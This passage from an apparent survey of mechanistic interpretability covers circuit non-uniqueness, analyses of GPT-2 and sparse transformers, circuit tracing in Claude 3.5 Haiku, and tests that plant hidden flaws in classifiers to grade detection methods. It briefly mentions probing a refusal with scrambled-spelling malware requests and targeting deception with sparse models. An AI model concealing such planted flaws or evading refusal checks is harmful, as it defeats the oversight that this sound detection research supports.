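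The four candidate circuits contain both components, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or neither. To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0 and compare the circuit's output with the network's. The last two columns of the table show what happens when we also force a component to 1. If that component is outside the circuit, forcing it does not change the circuit's output.

| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
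|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four circuits match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs (the first two columns), so the usual faithfulness test can't distinguish between them.

Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components, even though only that circuit describes the whole network. It also leaves a tie between $A$ alone and $B$ alone. Swapping the names of $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

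"Smallest" is also ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades of minimal circuit and gives an example of a circuit with three components. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing a particular pair leaves a component that works alone. Someone who removed only one component at a time would conclude that all three were necessary.

Forcing single components makes the explanation identifiable in the two-pathway example. With $A$ forced to 1, the network outputs 1 even when $X$ is 0, but the circuit with $B$ alone still outputs 0. This rules out $B$ alone, and forcing $B$ rules out $A$ alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both components passes every test.

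In this example, ablating $A$ when $X$ is 1 changes nothing, because $B$ is still active, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use $A$. Forcing $A$ on when $X$ is 0 shows that it does. For the X-ray classifier, this would mean painting the token out of Mount Sinai images and also painting it into NIH images. Both tests are necessary, because if the classifier raised the score only when it detected both the token and the texture, removing the token would change the score but adding it to an NIH image would not.

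Switching off heads left it unclear whether Muhumuza and Kalenzi's vision transformer relied on the hospital's text in the images. Adding that text to images that lack it might also show whether the model did.

More tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that, in a larger network, nobody knows in advance which tests will separate the pathways. With 144 attention heads, there are 144 tests of individual heads and 10,296 tests of pairs, and some pathways may be active only for certain inputs.

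### When only the analysis changes

Researchers could test stability, Hadamard's third condition, by retraining the network. A less demanding test is to keep the network fixed and change only the settings of the analysis.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task common in circuit research. The model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with the right name. Mahale's concern was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation describing their general logic. Two competent analysts who examine the same system with the same tool should file compatible statements.

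Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst could defend:

- the rule that scores connections during the search
- the method of ablation
- the altered sentences that supply replacement activations
- the metric that judges the circuit
- the threshold that sets its size
- the form of the prompts
- the random seed, which determines which prompts the analysis uses

Every option came from published software. One search rule failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers the behaviour mainly depends on and how many components it involves.

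The flip rate is the chance that two different combinations lead to different statements. If $N$ combinations produce a statement and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, it is:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers, and the next (28.5%) was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement should be fit to file only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it, and preferably 90% or 95%. Even the vaguest version, with only two possible statements, reached just 73% agreement. Fixing the metric lowered the flip rate more than fixing any of the other six choices, but only to 59.4%.

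Much of this instability comes from the size of the circuits, as Mahale recognises. About a third have 10 connections, and more than a quarter have 10,000. Size also affects Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its connections. A circuit of 10 connections entirely inside one of 10,000 would share only 0.1% by this measure, although the two wouldn't conflict.

A fairer comparison uses circuits of the same size and a statement that mentions only the layers. The flip rate is then 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about the model, but often not enough to determine whether early or late layers matter more.

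The average of 27.1% also combines different results for large and small circuits. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size. Among circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, which a person might be able to read, 34% to 58% of same-size pairs disagreed.

Chance variation between runs explains very little of this, since fixing the random seed lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux and two colleagues likewise found that repeated runs on the same task in GPT-2 small produced circuits that overlapped by 89% on average. An analyst who gets nearly the same circuit on every run may therefore be too confident, because another analyst using different settings could get a different circuit just as consistently. Mahale studied only one model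 and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

### Do larger networks have the same problem?

Méloux and colleagues accept that tiny networks might be misleading, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why. The evidence so far suggests that it doesn't. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits contain 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and each was correct on every example when run alone. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. Because the circuits are similar in size, a difference in size can't explain the low overlap.

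The two circuits aren't simple backups for each other the way $A$ and $B$ are. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit remained. Either the shared connections are very important or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. So a circuit can do a task perfectly on its own without being a good guide to how the whole network does it.

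Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive listing to newer language models, limiting it to 12 neurons at a time, which have 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying its hero, Simba, to reach the answer "Scar". Overwriting the 12 neurons with their activations from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then looked for two subsets that shared no neurons and each had this effect, and found them for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

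Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming. If it holds, researchers may be able to find unique circuits for behaviours that a model performs confidently.

### Different circuits, same computation

Different circuits may also compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words and has to continue the sequence when it starts again. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. Connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In four of the five models, the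 connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

If this is typical, there may be one correct explanation at the level of the computation, which researchers could find by combining many runs. Mahale's flip rate would then partly reflect which of several equivalent circuits the software happened to select.

Mahale replies that equivalent circuits should get the same examples right. Pairs of circuits in Mahale's study agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was correct. But many of the circuits did the task badly, so their disagreement doesn't show that good circuits compute different things. Accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give.

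Even if all the good circuits compute the same thing, researchers still have to interpret it. In the XOR experiment, one circuit could have hundreds of interpretations, so settling which circuit to study would not settle how to interpret it.

### Stricter tests and useful explanations

The two-pathway example suggests that stricter causal tests could make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

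These tests depend on how researchers translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any translation is allowed, however complicated, then every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the name task, with 100% interchange accuracy. These models can't do the task, so the match came from the translation rather than the network.

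Allowing only linear translations, which are weighted sums of activations, avoids this result. But it assumes that networks store their features linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some features are stored in other ways. A stricter test can therefore make an explanation unique only under an assumption about how networks represent information that nobody has shown to hold in general.

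One could also deny that uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. A hospital might similarly accept any explanation that predicts the classifier's scores and shows how to change them.

Dismissing uniqueness is reasonable as long as the rival explanations keep agreeing. Physicists can show mathematically that their two formulations are equivalent. Nobody has shown this for two explanations of the X-ray classifier, one based on the token and the other on the image's border. These explanations agree at Mount Sinai if every image there has both the token and the border, but they predict different scores at a new hospital that uses the same token with a different border. A full explanation is supposed to work for any X-ray from any hospital, so defenders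 of full explanation can't dismiss uniqueness unless they can tell that the rivals agree on untested images.

### Which of these replies protect a targeted finding

The claim that a network uses a particular marker is much easier to defend. Suppose a team paints the marker into 1,000 NIH images and measures the average change in the score. Because the network, the images and the alteration are fixed, the result is a single number, no matter how many circuits fit the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that ablation can identify the effect of changing a component, but not whether the mechanism is located there.

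*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intervention shows that changing one thing changes the output under the conditions tested, but not that this is the only mechanism or that the effect will be the same in new conditions.

The argument from usefulness therefore applies to the finding about the token, which only has to predict what happens when someone adds or removes the token. The team can also test the finding causally without running into Sutter and colleagues' problem, because it alters the image and doesn't have to translate any activations. The finding doesn't depend on there being only one explanation, so it doesn't matter here whether tiny networks are misleading.

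A finding about a component inside the network is easier to misinterpret. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in a small language model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, the answers hardly changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city, so the first result doesn't show that they store facts about capitals. A team that ablates a supposed token detector should likewise check what happens when it inserts activations from images without the token.

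Probes also need to be compared with a baseline, such as probes on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. A successful probe for the token might therefore show only that the token is easy to detect in the image.

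Researchers can also mislabel a component. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a pneumonia model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to hospital markings. To guard against such errors, they label each neuron 100 times, each time with a different random resample of the test images, and report the most common labels that together cover at least 95 of the runs. They prove a lower bound on the chance that this set contains the right label, if the right label is among the candidates and fits the neuron clearly better than the others. The method can't find "hospital marking" unless someone includes it among the candidates.

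## Attempts to explain whole behaviours

A natural first step towards a full explanation is to explain one behaviour completely. Researchers have come closest in tiny networks that do only one thing. In larger networks their explanations cover less, and it is harder to measure how much is missing.

### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer does modular addition. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. Its attention heads move information between the words of the input, and its layers of neurons process the information at each word. Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours. For example, 55 plus 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible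 sums without giving it the rule, and it learned to get nearly all the others right.

The network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $n$ has the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6°, so 55 is at 293.1° and 71 is at 286.7° once we drop the full turns. To add $a = 55$ and $b = 71$, the network does the following:

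1. It looks up the sine and cosine of each number's angle at each frequency.
2. Its attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine of the two angles added together. If the angles are $x$ and $y$, this is $\cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. A similar formula gives the sine. At frequency 14, the combined angle is 219.8°.
3. For every possible answer $c$, it calculates $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ has the same angle as the sum. The angle of 13 is also 219.8°, so 13 gets a 1.
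4. It adds up the results for all five frequencies, and the answer with the largest total wins.

One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer, 13, from every wrong one. At frequency 14, each step is 44.6°, so the eight steps from 13 to 21 come to 356.8°, almost a full turn, and 21 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for 13. The other frequencies separate the two. If all five count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 gets 1.4.

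This account covers every sum the network can receive, and it fits on half a page. This is consistent with Suzuki and Wang's theorem about the length of explanations, because a short program can do modular addition.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing parts of the network with formulas. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the error on new sums by about 80%, so the unexplained 5% was not helping. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the error sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%.

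The account of the individual neurons is less complete. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the error by only 3%. The other 79 fit less well. Coverage is therefore about 95% measured by output scores and 85% measured by number of neurons.

The explanation also explained grokking, in which networks learning this task first memorise their examples and then, much later, suddenly start getting new sums right. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network to measure how well each did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. The network had developed the circular method gradually, from about the 1,400th pass through the training data to the 9,400th, while its accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

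Someone watching only the network's answers would have missed this. But the researchers had to know the finished algorithm before they could look for early signs of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures this way. The method therefore can't yet be used to predict an ability that nobody has seen. The explanation also doesn't apply to every network that adds, since some learn a different method, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls the "Pizza" algorithm.

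### What an explanation can prove

A stricter way to measure an explanation is by what it lets us prove about a model's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 even smaller transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Each has a single attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, then copies whatever it attends to. Since the largest number gets most of the attention, the network usually outputs it.

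The researchers then used this explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The simplest proof doesn't use the explanation and consists of running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most of this computation, but it has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values would lower accuracy the most. Ordinary ablation instead replaces those parts with zeros or averages.

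| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the network | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Intermediate | The network's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | Also the pattern of attention and copying | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The intermediate proof saves work by checking only simpler sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For this kind of network, those checks are enough to show that it is right on a sequence of four numbers.

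The short proof avoids checking even all of those, and one of its steps shows how understanding a network can improve a guarantee. When two parts of the network both depend on the largest number, a proof that uses little computation takes the worst case of each part separately, so it may use 5 as the largest number in one part and 60 in the other. If the second part depends on little besides the largest number, the researchers can move its average output for each value of that number into the first part, so that most of the calculation uses the same number throughout. Without this step, the short proof guarantees only 34.9%.

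The explanation "it attends to the largest number and copies it" is incomplete. A proof that relies on it heavily loses about 30 percentage points, partly because the explanation ignores small irregularities. Gross and colleagues compared short proofs of the same type and got tighter guarantees for networks whose attention was closer to this simple description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading explanations in general, because proofs score better when the explanation is both accurate and simple.

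The main obstacle to using these proofs on larger networks is that small errors add up. Attention depends on the product of several tables of weights. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well, but when they approximated each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. In practice the errors mostly don't combine like that, but the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't. If so, even someone who understands every part of a large network may be unable to prove much about the whole. The researchers suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

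### A circuit in GPT-2

Both of those networks learned only one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain one behaviour of a general language model, GPT-2 small. They chose the name task, which they call indirect object identification. In the sentence about Anna and Tom, the model should answer "Anna".

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that "Tom" has appeared before. Others use that information to reduce attention to "Tom". A third group, the name movers, attends to the other name and copies it to the output. The remaining groups support these three, substitute for the name movers or counteract them.

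Wang and colleagues measured performance as the average lead of the right name's score over the wrong name's. The whole model had a lead of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. They wrote $F(M)$ for the model's lead and $F(C)$ for the circuit's, and turned the three usual tests of a circuit into calculations:

- **Faithfulness.** The difference between $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
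- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should still perform alike after the same heads are missing from both. For any set of heads $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- **Minimality.** For each head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes its contribution visible.

The completeness test can catch a second pathway missing from the circuit, because removing the first pathway stops the circuit from working but not the model. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group. When they searched for the heads whose removal would most widen the gap between the circuit and the model, the gap rose to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

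Faithfulness alone is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A cruder circuit left out two of the seven groups of heads, yet its lead was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. One of the omitted groups consists of eight backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, performance fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated.

The explanation also has a much larger gap, because it covers attention heads but not the layers of neurons. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed any one of these layers except the first, but it failed completely when they removed all the layers after the first. These later layers therefore do something essential that the circuit does not explain.

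The choice of ablation narrows the explanation further. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which names are in the sentence but keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses between Anna and Tom but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

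Within those limits, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model works by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated the wrong name had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

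They found the circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. Software can now do much of this, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a fully automated method that gives a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than earlier methods. AI agents may soon do more of the interpretation too, but the name task has become a poor test of them, because an agent that reports the right heads may be remembering them. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5's answer describes the circuit's main groups and lists particular heads, citing published work and tutorials, but credits the discovery to the wrong organisation.

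### Networks trained to be readable

The GPT-2 circuit is complicated partly because its units are so large. Each of its 26 heads contains 64 channels, more than 1,600 in total, and each channel may do several jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training networks that are easier to take apart. They trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, because a neuron with few connections has less room to mix unrelated jobs. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

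The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a set level when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the whole training data. This is a harder test than the one for GPT-2, because an average over all kinds of code doesn't contain hints about the task. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

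The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. Counted in the smallest units the researchers use, the circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it does the task almost perfectly.

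A circuit for closing lists gave the best evidence that such explanations can predict behaviour. The model must close one bracket if a list stands alone and two if it is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would dilute the average and cause the model to close only one bracket. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also caused the model to add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

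In this case a nearly full explanation of one behaviour revealed a fault nobody was looking for. A programmer could also have found it by testing long lists, but would have had to think of testing them.

The simplified account of the list circuit uses six channels and leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them. For a third task, remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string, the researchers believe they know the two-step algorithm but could not break it entirely into parts that each have one clear meaning. They chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. They also say that fixing activations at their averages is not a perfect test. A stricter test would swap activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and check that nothing changes.

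Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights have smaller circuits and predict better, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They conclude that it won't be feasible to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, this way or to interpret them fully with this method.

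The main limitation is that these sparse models are new, so explaining how one closes quotation marks doesn't explain how any existing model does it. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second experiment, on when to end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a sparse model could partly explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues propose building bridged sparse models for a few important behaviours, such as deception, which would make the method similar to targeted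 search.

Another approach, parameter decomposition, tries to split an ordinary network's weights into a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. If it worked on large networks, it would avoid the need for training a new model.

### Tracing single answers in a commercial model

Anthropic has applied circuit methods to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, is trained so that its features reproduce the output of the model's layers of neurons. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model" that is easier for people to interpret than the original.

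The replacement is only a rough copy. The best one for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest words by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement for Haiku used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word, and its reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

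To study one prompt, researchers correct the copy. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and keep the attention patterns the same as in the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence of understanding, because the error nodes guarantee it. How much of the answer depends on the error nodes is more important.

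The researchers answer it with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the words of the prompt, the features and the error nodes influence each other and the output. They scale the strengths of the links into each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a table $A$. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the influence along paths of two links, and so on, so the total influence along all paths is:

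$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt, and the rest traces back to error nodes. The completeness score is less strict, since each important node whose inputs are mostly explained raises it. One example graph from the 18-layer model scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness.

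Even these graphs are too large to read. They can have millions of links for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. One graph cut to 55 nodes had a completeness score of 0.70.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate step isn't the only route to the answer.

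Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate of a quarter is informal and measures how often the researchers learned something, so it can't be compared with the 87% for the GPT-2 circuit.

One reason the graphs fail is that they don't explain attention. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because it had marked "B" as the correct answer. The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In July 2025 Anthropic published an extension that explains attention through interactions between features. Gao and colleagues regard it as progress but say that it doesn't usually produce simple circuits, because the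 computation is spread over many attention heads.

Unusual inputs cause another kind of failure. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Errors also build up through the network, much as they did in the proofs about tiny transformers. When the researchers changed a feature in both the corrected copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but differed considerably after many. The graphs are therefore more reliable for tracing effects across a few layers than across many.

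Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining different kinds of features, not by following a single formula. Some features respond to the approximate size of the sum, while others act like entries in a table, for instance by detecting that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent in such problems, whereas five frequencies were enough to describe modular addition in a small network.

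The researchers could check their labels against all 10,000 problems, and they found many mistakes. For example, they had labelled a feature as representing sums ending in 5 when it represented "6 plus 9". They expect labels to be even less reliable when nobody can list every case, as with the many kinds of refusal.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary results on the same problem. Two features seemed to mean "green", but only one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other turned out to concern computer colour codes. Claude Opus 4.7 then tried to pick, from each of ten groups of three to five similar features, the one that would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw examples of text that activated the features, and 0.355 when it also saw which words and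 later features they promoted. A graph can therefore show the right connections between features even when the descriptions of those features are misleading.

### From one behaviour to a whole model

The tools are becoming more widely available. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes free software for finding circuits made of features, which its developers have tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. But drawing a graph of a circuit in a large model is not the same as explaining the model. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network.

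It is also unclear whether researchers could explain a whole model by collecting explanations of its behaviours. In the sparse model, the four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably matter for other tasks. Someone who had explained all 20 tasks would still not know what those components do in general, or whether the list of tasks was complete.

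An alternative is to explain the weights one by one, whatever task they serve. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted this way. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters. The approach comes closer to what full explanation requires because it measures how much of the network it explains and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but so far it works only on models built for the purpose.

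Researchers can explain some narrow behaviours almost completely, especially in small networks, but no one has explained a whole frontier model this fully. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that doing so may be impossible, because more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

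## Controlled tests: finding flaws that were planted

A search for flaws in an ordinary network is hard to grade because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. Researchers get around this by training a network to have a particular flaw, hiding the flaw from the people or programs that will search for it, and then comparing the searchers' answers with the flaw they planted. They often call such a network a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

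The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that the searchers find. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound networks, or of harmless features, that they wrongly report as flawed. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires some networks without the flaw. The researchers also need to try a simpler method on the same networks, such as asking the model questions, because reading a network's internals may not be worth the trouble if questions work just as well.

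For the X-ray classifier, the researchers could paste the token onto every pneumonia image before training, then give the finished classifier to an engineer who has never seen the training images.

### A tag, a pattern of stripes and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a similar test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained classifiers to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and tell dog breeds apart. They planted an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class.

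To check that the flaw had taken hold, they added the artefact to new images and counted how often the classifier switched to the class it had seen with the artefact. If $f(x)$ is the class the model gives to an ordinary image $x$, $c$ is the artefact and $j$ is the class trained with it, the spurious score is:

$$P\big[f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

A model counted as defective if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

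They then tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that affect the model's answer. Concept scores measure how strongly a concept, such as the wrist or the tag, affects a class. They require the user to collect images of the concept, which the method uses to find a direction for it in the activations. The third kind ranks the training images by their influence on the model's answer for a given image.

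Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar two heat maps look, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across four heat-map methods for the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Preferred result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model's map of an image with the artefact, and a map highlighting only the artefact | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
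| Defective and sound models' maps of ordinary images | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Defective and sound models' maps of images with the artefact | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one. They did not reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The maps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't use it. For sound models, the maps of tagged images had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map of the tag alone, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 for defective models. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be confident that the model relies on it.

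The middle row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the artefact and has only ordinary images. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar. But the engineer would usually have no unflawed copy of the model for comparison, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag.

Concept scores detected the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but not their reliance on the blur. The scores also worked only when someone tested the right concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, the defective and sound models looked alike. An automatic version, which cuts images into segments and treats each as a possible concept, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples. Rankings of training images had a similar weakness, because the engineer would have to start from an image with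 the artefact.

### What people did with the explanations

A heat map could still help someone in a way that a similarity score doesn't capture, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

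| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

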